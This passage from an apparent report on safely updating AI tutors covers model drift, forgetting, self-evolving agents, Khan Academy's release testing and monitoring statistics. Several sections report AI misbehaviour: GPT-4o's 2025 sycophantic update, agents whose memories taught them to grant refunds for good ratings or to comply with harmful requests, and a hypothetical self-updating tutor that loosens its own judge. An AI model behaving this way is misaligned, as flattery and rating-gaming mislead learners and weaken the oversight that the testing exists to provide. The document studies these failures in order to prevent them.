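If the provider offers dated copies of a model, developers can protect themselves against provider changes by fixing the version. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared two such copies of OpenAI's GPT-4, from March and June 2023. A tutor fixed to the March copy would have kept it when the June one appeared. But the provider can eventually withdraw the old copy, forcing the developer to switch on the provider's timetable. Fixing the version also doesn't prevent drift or protect against edits to the tutor's instructions, memory or knowledge base, which can alter replies as much as a new version can.

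A model's name doesn't identify a specific version. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year of its launch, all under the same name. A pupil who uses ChatGPT itself as a tutor receives such updates automatically.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that the new version was far too agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. That night OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives, to limit the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the same week, reports that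 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, with several reward signals scoring each reply. The April update changed how the model used feedback, memory and fresher data. One of the changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

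Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a pupil defends a wrong answer and the model can either correct the pupil or agree. The main signal scores the correction at 0.8 and the agreement at 0.5, while the signal based on user ratings scores them at 0.4 and 0.9. If the main signal has 85% of the weight, the correction scores higher overall, at 0.74 to 0.56. Now suppose three changes each take eight percentage points off that weight. After any one of them, the correction still leads by 0.71 to 0.59. All three together reduce the weight to 61%, and the agreement then leads by 0.66 to 0.64. A developer who tested the changes one at a time would miss this reversal.

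The update did well on most of OpenAI's checks. Results were generally good on the offline tests, which cover mathematics, coding and personality, among other things. In a live comparison, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But no test in the release process measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the positive results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

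These are the company's own accounts, and they include no measurements of how much more agreeable the model became. The explanation of the cause is an early assessment, but the shorter account also attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, and the company had little reason to invent a fault in its own testing.

Neither account discusses students, so the effect on them has to be inferred. If a pupil answers 2/6 to 1/4 + 1/2 and explains, "I added the tops and the bottoms," an over-agreeable tutor might praise the method and move on. It could also mislead a pupil who has correctly written 3/4 and then wonders whether the answer should be 2/6, because that pupil needs the tutor to disagree.

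The damage would spread to the mastery estimate if the language model also marked the answers. In the earlier example, the wrong answer lowered the pupil's estimated mastery from 45% to 23%. If the model marks 2/6 as correct, the same formula instead raises the estimate to 82%. A second wrong answer marked correct raises it to 96%, and the tutor counts the skill as mastered after two wrong answers. A tutor that checks sums with ordinary code would keep its estimate accurate, even if its conversation became too flattering.

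Pupils probably wouldn't complain, just as those who used GPT Base in the Turkish trial didn't notice that it had harmed their learning.

### Changed behaviour and lost ability

A model can change a lot while keeping the same name, as GPT-4 did in 2023. Chen and colleagues gave the March and June versions 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, and asked them to reason step by step about whether each was prime. The March version got 84.0% right and the June version 51.1%, about what guessing would achieve.

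The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that the study had measured a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. Much of the data fits that reading. The June copy called 98.7% of the numbers composite, so it was right about nearly all the composite numbers and wrong about nearly all the primes. It had also stopped writing out its reasoning, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four. When the researchers asked for just a yes or no, the March copy scored 59.6% and the June copy 51.0%, so most of the gap came from the missing reasoning. But to show that the June copy could still do the task, someone would have had to find instructions that made it write out its reasoning again.

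A wrong answer affects a pupil the same way whether the model has lost an ability or only changed its behaviour. The difference matters to a developer because rewriting the instructions may restore a behaviour but can't restore a lost ability.

Over the same months, GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, improved on this test from 49.6% to 76.2%. In March it tended to write "No" first and then reason to the opposite conclusion, so the researchers' scoring marked those replies wrong. A tutor's software can make the same mistake if it reads only the first word of a reply. Both models are long out of date, and their scores don't show how well current models perform. But instructions that worked with one version, such as an instruction to give hints and not answers, may still fail with the next.

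### Why new training can erase old skills

A language model stores what it has learned in billions of numbers called weights, and most skills share weights with others. Training on new material adjusts the weights to reduce errors on that material. Unless the developer adds a safeguard, these adjustments can damage older skills, a problem researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. A tutor retrained on a term of chemistry lessons could get worse at algebra, or at holding back answers.

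Hoy and Celik (2025), in *STABLE*, list several classic remedies, one of which is a penalty for moving the weights on which old skills depend. In elastic weight consolidation, the best-known method of this kind, training minimises

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here L_new is the error on the new material, θᵢ is one weight, θᵢ* is its value before the new training, and Fᵢ estimates how much the old skills depend on that weight. The developer chooses λ, which sets the strength of the penalty.

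For example, suppose two weights are both 1 and the new material requires them to add up to 3, so L_new is (θ₁ + θ₂ − 3)². The old skill depends heavily on the first weight (F₁ = 10) and very little on the second (F₂ = 0.1). Ordinary training raises both to 1.5. With λ set to 1, the penalty keeps the first at about 1.01 and lets the second rise to about 1.94. The total is 2.95, so the model has learned nearly all the new material, and the estimated damage to the old skill is 96% smaller than with ordinary training.

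This works because the second weight was unimportant. If it mattered as much as the first, both would stop at about 1.14 and the model would close only 29% of the gap. The method also protects only the skills shown in the examples that the developer used to calculate F. If those examples contain algebra solutions but no conversations in which the tutor rightly withheld one, the penalty won't specifically protect that restraint.

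### A model that writes its own training material

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which the model writes its own training data instead of retraining only on a developer's. The model reads a passage and writes notes listing its implications. It then trains on those notes and answers questions about the passage without seeing it again. A second training loop rewards the notes that led to the best answers, so the model learns to write more useful ones.

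The researchers tested this on short factual passages, using a model with about seven billion weights. The model answered 32.7% of questions about the passages correctly before training on them and 33.5% after training on the passages alone. Adding its own notes to the training material raised the score to 39.7%. After the model learned to write better notes, the score rose to 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% it reached with notes from OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1.

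The team then gave the model a series of passages, retrained it after each one and retested it on all the earlier ones. Its scores on those earlier passages declined gradually as the updates accumulated but didn't collapse. The researchers had built in no protection against forgetting, so the result is a baseline, and a better design might do well.

Hoy and Celik added such protection with an automatic gate. In one version, the software tests the model on earlier material before and after each proposed update. If accuracy falls by more than a set limit, such as 7%, the software shrinks the update until the drop is within the limit, or rejects it if even a much smaller version would exceed the limit. In sequences of eight updates, this gate led to a larger total gain than two others, which measured changes in the model's confidence and in its word probabilities. The comparison uses the better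 of two evaluations for each gate, so it probably overstates the gains somewhat.

Neither experiment involved teaching. Both used questions with known answers, so the software could check immediately whether an update had worked. A tutor could use the same approach to learn the contents of a new syllabus. To learn to give better hints this way, it would need some measure of whether the hints help, which again raises the problem of choosing a reward.

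### What self-evolving agents can change

SEAL changes only the model. An *agent*, a language model that can take actions such as searching the web or running code, has more parts to change. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) divides these parts into the model itself, its context (instructions and memory), its tools and the architecture that connects them. It counts a change as evolution only if the change comes from the agent's own experience, lasts and is meant to improve future performance. It describes full autonomy, with no human intervention, as a goal, not current practice.

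The survey's education examples are tamer than the term "self-evolving" suggests:

- The mathematics tutor in *One Size doesn't Fit All* (2025) infers a student's learning style from a personal profile and adds matching advice to the model's instructions. This changes the lesson for one student, so it is adaptation.
- MathVC takes virtual students through planned stages of solving a problem.
- EduPlanner drafts a lesson plan, which other agents criticise and revise until it meets set goals.
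- SEFL uses language models in the roles of teacher and student to produce homework with feedback, and then trains a smaller feedback model on the results.
- i-vip, a platform for training teachers, refines its instructions after release using feedback from experts.

Of the five, i-vip comes closest to updating itself, but people supply the evidence for its changes. As the survey describes them, none of the five rewrites its own teaching for later pupils without human involvement.

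Gao and colleagues also find that researchers seldom test what happens to such systems over time. Most benchmarks reset the agent between tasks, which makes forgetting impossible to measure, and none tracks safety over a long series of changes. The survey gives a standard measure of forgetting, which is the average drop from the agent's best score so far to its current score on each earlier task. If a tutor's accuracy has fallen from 90% to 84% on fractions and from 80% to 68% on percentages, and has stayed at 85% on decimals, its forgetting score is six points. This average hides the 12-point fall on percentages, so a developer should look at each topic separately.

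### Safety losses in agents that change themselves

Researchers have started to measure how self-modification affects safety, though not in education. The agents in these experiments wrote code, browsed the web, dealt with customers or controlled simulated households.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested a coding agent that writes down strategies from past tasks and reads them before new ones. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code at first, but only 54.4% after three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. The underlying model's weights had not changed, so keeping the same model version would not have prevented the drop.

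Ratings can cause similar trouble. The same researchers simulated 100 conversations between customers and a service agent that remembered how people had rated it. The agent behaved safely until about the sixtieth conversation, then suddenly got much worse. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn good ratings. The researchers used only ten test questions for each check, so the exact course of the decline is uncertain. They also wrote 40 cases in which an agent's memory favoured a bad shortcut. In one, an agent whose memory favoured reassurance advised a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. On average, seven leading models took unsafe actions in 72% of the cases with the memories and in none without them.

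A tutor could learn a similar shortcut. If it records that pupils gave it a thumbs-up for revealing answers, it may reveal more of them, first to those pupils and then, if the memory is shared, to everyone.

Keeping bad examples out of the memory would not be enough. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories drawn only from harmless tasks, and all seven models they tested became more likely to carry out harmful requests. With GPT-4o, the share of harmful web requests that succeeded rose from 37% to 51%. To check whether longer instructions caused the increase, they replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, and the share was 38%. When an agent kept adding memories as it worked, its safety fell early and never returned to the starting level.

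The researchers think this happens because memories of completed tasks record how to act but never when to hold back. This seems especially relevant to tutoring, because a good tutor often has to withhold help it could easily give. A tutor with a memory full of solved problems might well learn to solve problems for pupils. But nobody has shown this with pupils, and the safety tests measured refusals of harmful requests, which are a different kind of restraint.

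The available remedies help only partly. Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat memories as references and make its own decisions, and its refusal rate recovered from 54.4% to 66.9%. Zhao and colleagues found that storing examples of refusals reduced the harm but also made agents refuse harmless requests. A tutor with such memories might deny a hint to a pupil who needed one.

Retraining the weights also made models less safe. Shao and colleagues found this in every model they examined that had set itself coding problems and trained on the solutions, and it didn't require harmful training data. Extra safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.8%, still below its starting level. Memory is easier to correct because it is usually text. A developer can read an entry such as "refunds earn high ratings" and delete it, but can't find the equivalent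 among billions of weights.

For these reasons, a tutor shouldn't retrain its own base model or rewrite the instructions and memory it uses for all pupils unless a person approves the result. Newer models may resist these effects better, but that claim would need evidence from tutoring, and the existing evidence suggests otherwise.

Approval also requires a sound test. *PACE* (2026) observes that self-evolving agents put almost all their effort into proposing changes and almost none into deciding whether to keep them. The paper's statistical test limits the chance of wrongly accepting any one change, but it doesn't limit the risk over a long series of updates. The safety rule tried on simulated diabetes patients has the same limitation.

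Small losses can also accumulate. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that a 1% loss of safety in each generation adds up to about 40% after 50 generations. The 40% figure is a calculation, not a measurement, and the service agent's sudden decline shows that losses needn't be gradual. By the same arithmetic, a tutor that lost 1% each week would lose 30% over a 36-week school year. A developer who compared each version only with the previous week's would see a 1% loss every time, so it is worth keeping September's version and testing every later one against it.

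## Testing an update before release

Testing each new version against the September version requires suitable measures, enough students and a rule for deciding whether to release it. Khan Academy has published an unusually detailed account of how it tests changes to Khanmigo, the conversational tutor it launched in 2023. Its staff propose these changes, so they aren't self-updates, but a tutor that proposed its own changes would need a pre-release check at least as good.

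### Khan Academy's procedure

*Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues, 2026) describes three steps. Developers first run the changed tutor on stored examples. If the new version seems fit to show to students, they run a *live experiment* for one or two weeks, randomly giving real students the old or the new version. If the measures improve, they launch the change.

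The stored examples catch only obvious faults. One set contains 63 past conversations in which Khanmigo gave away the final answer, and a new version should withhold it in all of them. Even if it does, it could still give away the answer in almost 5% of similar conversations. Staff built the set by having a language model search a random sample of replies for giveaways, which a human expert then confirmed. The model misses 29% of giveaways, so the set leaves out any kind it can't detect.

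These tests also stop after one reply, so they can't show what a student does next. Khan Academy used to choose between versions with them, but scores soon passed 80%, and sets of around a hundred examples were too small to detect further gains, since the margin of error at that score is about eight points. The team now chooses with live experiments, which use three kinds of measure.

| Kind | Measures | How the team treats them |
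|---|---|---|
| Primary | Next-item correctness, cognitive engagement | It won't sacrifice these for a secondary measure without analysis and justification |
| Secondary | Maths errors, giving away the answer before the student submits one, response time, turns per conversation, length and reading level of replies | These may get a little worse if a primary measure improves |
| Guardrail | Server errors, number of conversations | These show quickly whether an experiment has gone wrong |

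For its own exercises, Khan Academy measures next-item correctness, which is how often students who have used Khanmigo correctly answer another question in the same session without its help. For a separate feature, where students bring problems from elsewhere, the primary measure is cognitive engagement. A language model judges whether students explain, reason and discuss, or just ask for the answer.

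Next-item correctness is a much better measure than success with the tutor's help, which would have favoured GPT Base in the Turkish trial. But next-item correctness leaves out students who ask for help again or give up. Suppose 100 students try the next question alone and 60 get it right. If an update leads ten of the other 40 to ask for help again instead, the score rises from 60% to 67% (60 out of 90), although nobody has learned more. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* guards against a similar problem by also reporting outcomes for every student assigned to a version, including those who never reached a given question.

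### Forty experiments in five months

Khan Academy ran more than 40 experiments in the five months before the paper. Most produced small gains, but Udeshi and colleagues report that together they raised next-item correctness by 10% and cognitive engagement by 14%. These seem to be relative changes, so students who got 60% of next questions right, for example, would now get 66%.

If the totals come from adding up separate results, they are probably somewhat high. Forty experiments with two primary measures each make 80 comparisons. Even if none of the changes had an effect, about four comparisons would look significant at the usual 5% level, and about two of those would look like improvements. A team that launches whatever appears to help would count those two in its total. Comparing the current tutor directly with the version from five months earlier would give a more reliable total.

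One of the published gains doesn't meet the usual standard for statistical significance. When Khanmigo received a summary of the student's earlier attempts, next-item correctness rose by 3.37%, plus or minus 3.79%. The paper lists this as significant, but the interval, from -0.42% to 7.16%, includes zero. The interval for the rise in turns per conversation, 2.49% plus or minus 2.69%, also includes zero. The change may well help students, but it should have failed a release test that required a significant gain.

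Khan Academy ran a "do no harm" test of moving Khanmigo's main replies from OpenAI's GPT-4o to the newer GPT-4.1, meaning that it would switch if the new model matched the old one. The new model gave away the final answer 97% less often, and conversations had about 10% more turns. Making the same switch in the component that checks the maths shortened conversations by 3.5% and raised cognitive engagement by 19%. A developer therefore can't test a new model in one part of a tutor and assume the result holds for the others.

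In another experiment, two measures conflicted. The maths checker examines the student's work before Khanmigo replies, and it used to add guidance that could be long. Limiting this guidance cut answer-giving by 85.5%, but cognitive engagement fell by 18%. Udeshi and colleagues think that students who no longer got the answer asked for it more often, which counts as passive behaviour. If so, the tutor improved even though measured engagement fell. Their explanation is plausible but based on observation, and the shorter guidance could also have made the conversations less useful. Software that ranked versions by only one of these measures would have accepted or rejected the change depending on which one it used.

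Some students try to coax the answer out of Khanmigo, and when an update makes this harder, they soon find new ways to do it. Khan Academy eventually loses part of each gain as a result. The 85.5% and 97% reductions are therefore likely to shrink after launch, and measuring them again a month or two later would show by how much.

The primary measures improved over Thanksgiving and Christmas for reasons unrelated to any update. Udeshi and colleagues believe that the students who use the platform during the holidays, when no teacher requires it, are more motivated. Running both versions at the same time keeps a developer from attributing this rise to an update. But an experiment held entirely during the holidays would still show how the update works for motivated students, who may use hints very differently from students who are required to use the platform.

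### Showing that a new version is no worse

A small test will miss most differences between two versions, so finding no significant difference doesn't show that they are equally good. In a *non-inferiority test*, the developer first sets a margin, the largest acceptable loss. The new version passes only if the data rule out a loss larger than the margin.

Suppose students get 60% of next questions right with the old version and 59.5% with the new one, and the largest acceptable drop is two percentage points. With 1,000 answers for each version, the 95% interval for the change runs from −4.8 to +3.8 points. The update fails because it could be nearly five points worse, even though the difference isn't statistically significant. With 9,400 answers for each version, the interval runs from −1.9 to +0.9 points, so the update passes.

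The number of answers needed for each version is roughly

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the success rate and d is the margin. The value of z₁ depends on how often the test may pass an update whose true loss equals the margin, and z₂ on how often it should pass an update as good as the current version. For error rates of 2.5% and 20%, they are 1.96 and 0.84. With p at 0.6 and d at 0.02, n is about 9,400. Halving the margin to 0.01 would require four times as many answers, about 37,700.

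Khan Academy's account of its "do no harm" test doesn't state a margin. It doesn't list next-item correctness among the significant changes, but a school can't tell from this how large a loss would still be consistent with the data.

The formula also treats answers as independent, but answers from one student resemble one another. In *AI Tutoring After Mistakes*, a plan for a year-long trial of a tutor called NUMI, Oreopoulos (2026) puts the correlation between one student's answers at about 0.40 and expects about 24 answers from each of 2,000 students. A standard correction divides the total by 1 + (24 − 1) × 0.40, or 10.2, so the 48,000 answers carry about as much information as 4,700 independent ones. To match 9,400 independent answers per version, a developer would need about 4,000 students on each version, each answering 24 questions. Adjusting for students' earlier performance somewhat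 reduces the number of students needed.

Khan Academy mostly avoids this problem by randomly assigning a version to each conversation instead of each student. The same student may get the old version on Monday and the new one on Tuesday, so differences between students largely cancel out. But what the student learned on Monday affects Tuesday's answers, which makes the two versions look more alike. This would hide an improvement in an ordinary test, but it makes a bad update more likely to pass a non-inferiority test.

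Medical researchers face a related problem when patients switch treatments during a trial. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of participants switch, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior treatment can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. In the tutor calculation, if a tenth of the answers in each group reflect the other version, a true loss of two points appears as 1.6 points, and the update passes about 8% of the time.

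Most updates also have to satisfy several measures at once. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) explains how the music service Spotify handles this. Its success metrics should improve, and its guardrail metrics have to pass non-inferiority tests. (Khan Academy instead uses "guardrail" for metrics that detect a faulty experiment.) Spotify also checks all these metrics for significant deterioration and verifies that the experiment was sound.

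Requiring an update to pass every guardrail makes a good update more likely to fail, without making a bad one more likely to get through. If a harmless update has an 80% chance of passing each of four independent tests, it has only a 41% chance of passing them all. Restoring the overall chance to at least 80% takes about 15,600 independent answers per version instead of 9,400. A developer impatient with rejections may be tempted to drop a guardrail, so people should settle the list of guardrails before they see any results.

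### Small losses that add up

Ten updates that each lower the success rate by two points would together lower it by 20, for example from 60% to 40%. Whether all ten would be released depends on the rule. Under the non-inferiority test above, an update that loses two points passes only 2.5% of the time, so ten in a row would be almost impossible. If the rule instead allows any update that doesn't cause a statistically significant drop, and each test uses 1,000 answers per version, such an update passes about 85% of the time, and all ten have roughly a 20% chance of passing.

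The stricter test still misses many smaller losses. With 9,400 answers per version, a one-point loss passes about 29% of the time and a half-point loss about 56%. If 40 updates in a row each lowered next-item correctness by half a point, about 22 would pass and correctness would fall by 11 points. This case is pessimistic, because real updates would include some improvements. It is more plausible for software that keeps optimising a proxy measure, because all its changes could reduce real learning.

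Medical researchers call this "biocreep". Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?*, describe how a slightly inferior treatment becomes the standard for the next trial, and how this can repeat over a series of trials. For migraine drugs, *A victim of its own progress* recommends basing the non-inferiority margin partly on the original evidence for the comparison drug, not only on its result in a later trial against another drug.

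A tutor's developer can also test each update against September's version, which is still available. If the two-point margin is measured from that version, accumulated losses soon use it up, and further harmful updates become much less likely to pass. This requires keeping a copy of the whole tutor, including its base model. If the provider is about to withdraw that model, the developer should compare it directly with its replacement while both are available. Otherwise, later versions can't be compared with September's, even indirectly.

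### When an AI does the marking

Khan Academy uses language models to judge cognitive engagement, maths errors and answer-giving, because people can't read enough conversations by hand. The judge of maths errors is the weakest of the three. Measured against human experts' judgments, it wrongly flags 5% of correct work and misses 41% of real errors.

Suppose an update doubles the share of conversations with a maths error, from 4% to 8%. Before the update, the judge catches 59% of the real errors, which is 2.4% of all conversations, and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, another 4.8%. It therefore reports 7.2%. Afterwards, the same sum gives 9.3%. The true rate has doubled, but the reported rate has risen by less than a third. Before the update, two-thirds of the flagged conversations contain no error at all. (This treats the published rates as applying to whole conversations. If they apply to single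 messages, a long conversation has several chances of a false alarm.)

Khan Academy corrects for this in its live experiments. In the simplest form of correction, the developer subtracts the 5% false-alarm rate from the reported rate and divides the result by 0.54, which is 1 − 0.05 − 0.41. This turns 7.2% back into about 4% and 9.3% into about 8%, but it also magnifies random variation. Even if the judge's error rates were known exactly, measuring a true rate of 4% would take about six times as many conversations as with a perfect judge.

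The correction works only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the new version as on the old one. A new base model may set out its working more neatly, so that the judge raises fewer false alarms. If the false-positive rate drops from 5% to 3% while real errors rise from 4% to 8%, the judge reports an error rate of 7.5%, which the old correction reduces to 4.6%. People should therefore mark a sample of the new version's conversations before relying on the judge, particularly if the update changes the base model. A self-updating tutor shouldn't be able to revise its own judge, because a more lenient judge would make every later update look better.

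In one experiment, Khan Academy tried to speed up replies by no longer running its maths checker outside maths courses, even though other subjects contain some maths questions. Response times fell by about 6%. The results list no significant change in maths errors, but this judge could easily have missed a modest rise in, say, physics.

### Delayed learning, rare harms and small groups

A two-week test can't measure what students remember after a month, and its results may be a poor guide to it. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, AI support made students 8.5 points more likely to get the next attempt right after a mistake. A week later, students with AI support scored only 3.1 points higher on the first exercise they had practised, a difference that could have been due to chance (p = 0.065). These figures cover students who had to get three answers in a row right before moving on. That rule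 itself raised the share of students who got three in a row by 28.7 points, but on its own it produced no clear gain on the later test. An update that made such streaks more common could therefore pass a two-week test without producing lasting learning.

Khan Academy's method of assignment makes delayed learning particularly hard to study. A student who has used both versions over two weeks can take a test in week six, but nobody can tell how much each version affected the score. Delayed tests require each student to stay on one version. The planned NUMI trial does this for about eight weeks and tests retention three to five school weeks after practice. No developer could do that for 40 updates in five months. Running one such test each term, comparing the current tutor with the September version, would be more realistic.

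Measures taken from conversations also don't cover students who avoid the tutor. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, report a two-year randomised trial of Khan Academy with Khanmigo in the remedial maths sessions of 18 Tennessee middle schools. Maths scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year compared with the usual remedial work, about the same gain as earlier studies had found for Khan Academy without AI. Nearly all students tried Khanmigo, but the median student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. An update that improves Khanmigo's conversations may therefore do little for students who seldom start one.

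Low use can also let a bad update pass. *Through the looking glass* warns that a non-inferiority trial may produce a pass even if it can't distinguish an effective treatment from an ineffective one. Suppose a school measures success across all sessions with a mistake, and students use the tutor in 17% of them. If an update lowers success by ten points in those sessions, the overall average falls by 1.7 points. That is within a two-point margin, so a large enough test would pass the update. Measuring success only in conversations with the tutor avoids this dilution, but the developer then needs to check that the update hasn't changed who uses the tutor.

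In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, the organization's founder, Sal Khan, prefers the trial's estimate of 0.14 standard deviations, which he describes as the gain among students who stayed in the remedial programme for the whole second year. The researchers describe it as the implied effect of a full year's participation, which they calculated by scaling up the overall result. They had good reason not to compare only the students who stayed, because students leave the programme when they improve, and dropping them would remove many of the tutor's successes. A live experiment that counts only students who keep using the new version has a similar flaw, though the students it leaves out may be the ones the new version failed to help.

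Rare harms are hard to detect in a test. If an update causes one dangerous reply in 10,000 conversations, a test with 9,400 conversations on the new version has a 39% chance of containing none. Even if one occurs, it won't noticeably change an average, so somebody has to spot it. Staff can find these replies more reliably by writing messages that might provoke them and running those messages before any pupil sees the update. Udeshi and colleagues don't cover Khan Academy's separate systems for moderation and bias.

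Small groups of students cause the same difficulty even when the harm is common. If 5% of students read English as a second language, a two-point non-inferiority test for them alone still needs 9,400 independent answers per version, which means collecting about 188,000 per version from an ordinary mix of students. A test of normal size would include only 470 answers from this group per version, enough to rule out a loss of about nine points but not two. Checking the group separately is still worthwhile because it would clearly reveal a large loss that the main test could miss. If an update lowered the group's success rate by 20 points and affected nobody else, the overall average would fall by just one point, and the update would have a 29% chance of passing the main test.

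The Tennessee trial had the same limitation. Oreopoulos and Low found no significant differences between groups of students, but their data rule out only large ones. Khan told Barshay (2026), in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, that he doesn't regret releasing Khanmigo before knowing whether it worked. He is confident that the early release did "no harm", and cited its protections for student data, its safe conversations and its measures against cheating and false information. The trial gives him some support, since students assigned to the whole programme did slightly better on average. But it couldn't separate the tutor's effect from that of the practice exercises, and an average gain doesn't show that no group was harmed.

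### Releasing an update in stages

A developer can limit the damage from whatever the tests miss with a *staged release*, which gives the update to a few students first and then to more. The table assumes a tutor with 100,000 independent conversations a week, each followed by one question that students get right 60% of the time. The third column shows the smallest loss that the developer would detect 80% of the time from a week's data, and the last shows the harm from a very bad update.

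| Share of conversations on the new version | Conversations in a week | Smallest loss usually detected | Extra wrong answers if success falls by ten points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 4.4 points | 100 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 1.4 points | 1,000 |
| 50% | 50,000 | 0.9 points | 5,000 |

The first stage can catch a very bad update after about 100 wrong answers. The second can detect a loss of under two points. Expanding to half the conversations improves precision only a little, so it is mainly useful for collecting enough data on small groups. Releasing the update to everyone at once would cause 10,000 wrong answers in the first week and leave no students on the old version for comparison.

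Developers can test updates with existing tools. UpGrade, a free, open-source platform for experiments in educational software, assigns students to versions and records which version each student received. Carnegie Learning's MATHia has used it. Researchers can set what happens when a student changes class and whether students get the winning version once the experiment ends. Schools and districts can opt out of experiments altogether. ASSISTments and the course platform Canvas have similar tools.

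UpGrade can also assign whole classes, which matters for changes students notice. Classmates probably won't notice that their tutors use slightly different guess rates, but they will notice if one tutor tracks a skill that the other doesn't show, and their teacher then has to support two versions of the same lesson. Assigning whole classes avoids this but requires more students. For the NUMI trial, Oreopoulos calculated that assigning individual students would give an 80% chance of detecting the expected effect, compared with less than 65% for assigning whole classes.

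Khan Academy can run two experiments at once without any conversation being part of both. This makes each result easier to interpret, but the two changes may still interact badly once both go live, as OpenAI believes happened with the GPT-4o update it withdrew. The final stage of a release should therefore test all accepted changes together against the version students currently have.

A self-updating tutor also has to stop changing while a test runs. If the old and new versions share exercise ratings that the software recalculates every night, answers from students on the new version will alter what students on the old one see. The developer can give each version its own ratings or freeze them until the test ends. In the NUMI trial, researchers will freeze the tutor and check that it is ready before any student in the trial uses it. Khan Academy changed Khanmigo during its trial, setting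 it to open by default on exercise pages in January 2026, with a few months left. Message records show no detectable change in how much students used it, but if the update had increased use, the researchers would have had results for two different tutors.

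## Monitoring an update and undoing it

When Khan Academy made Khanmigo open by default partway through a trial, researchers could look for an effect because they knew the date of the change and had records of students' messages. Some faults show up only after release, and developers need similar records to work out which update caused them.

### What to record

Take the false fractions hint, "Use the bigger denominator for both fractions." A useful record of its release might look like this (the details are invented):

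| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Versions | Hints 41 → 42; student model 17, teaching policy 9, instructions 23, maths checker 6 and a dated copy of the base model, all unchanged |
| Data behind the change | Saved copy of 312 answers of 2/6, collected 2–27 February |
| Test results | Passed on the third attempt; both failed drafts attached |
| Approver | Name and date, or the limit set in advance that allowed the software to release it |
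| Exposure | Each pupil who saw the hint, with the time and version |

The record includes the unchanged components because an update to one part can break another, as may have happened with Carnegie Learning's gaming detectors. It also includes failed drafts because the more hints the software tests, the more likely it is that a useless one passes by chance. If it tests 20 useless hints and each has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

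Staff need the exposure log even if they know the release date, because during a staged release two classmates may use different versions on the same day. For difficulty ratings that change every night, the developer should keep the formula, all the students' answers and each night's ratings. Staff can then restore the ratings from before a fault and rerun the formula without the bad data.

Schools rarely see even the most basic information in such a record. EdReports' *AI in K-12 Instructional Materials* (2026) examined the public materials of ten providers and found that none of those selling tutoring or writing support clearly named the underlying AI model on its own site. In Apfel's *Study: EdTech Is Rushing AI Integration Before Proving It Works* (2026), a Pennsylvania principal says that some tools his school already used turned out to contain AI that nobody had told him about. Lora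 Kaiser, who runs a nonprofit that studies the education market, wants schools to be able to choose whether to accept each new AI feature. Schools would then also know when each feature was added, and could check that date if results later fell.

### An alarm for small, lasting changes

A tutor's weekly error rate goes up and down by chance, so staff can easily dismiss a small rise. A *cumulative-sum chart*, or cusum, adds up these rises. Each week the software calculates

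S = max(0, previous S + x − b − k)

Here x is the week's error rate, b is the baseline rate and k is an allowance for small variations. The sum S starts at zero, and the software raises an alarm when it passes a threshold. With a baseline of 4%, an allowance of 0.5 points and a threshold of 2 points, four weeks after an update might look like this:

| Week | Error rate | Excess over 4.5% | Running sum |
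|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 5.2% | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 5.4% | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 5.6% | 1.1 | 2.8 (alarm) |

No single week's error rate looks dramatic. If staff mark 380 replies a week and the true error rate is 4%, the weekly figure has a standard deviation of about one point, so 5.6% could easily occur by chance, but four high readings in a row are much less likely.

In *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) recommends an allowance of half the shift the chart is meant to detect, so 0.5 suits a rise of one point. The threshold is harder to choose. According to SAS, a statistics software company, the average wait for an alarm should be long when nothing has changed and short after a shift. But a higher threshold lengthens both waits. The table gives approximate average waits, assuming the weekly figures follow a bell curve.

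| Replies marked a week | Alarm rule | Wait for a false alarm | Wait to detect a rise from 4% to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 380 | One reading three standard deviations from the baseline | 370 weeks | 44 weeks |
| 380 | Running sum above 2 points | 39 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 380 | Running sum above 4 points | 340 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 1,520 | Running sum above 1 point | 260 weeks | Under 3 weeks |

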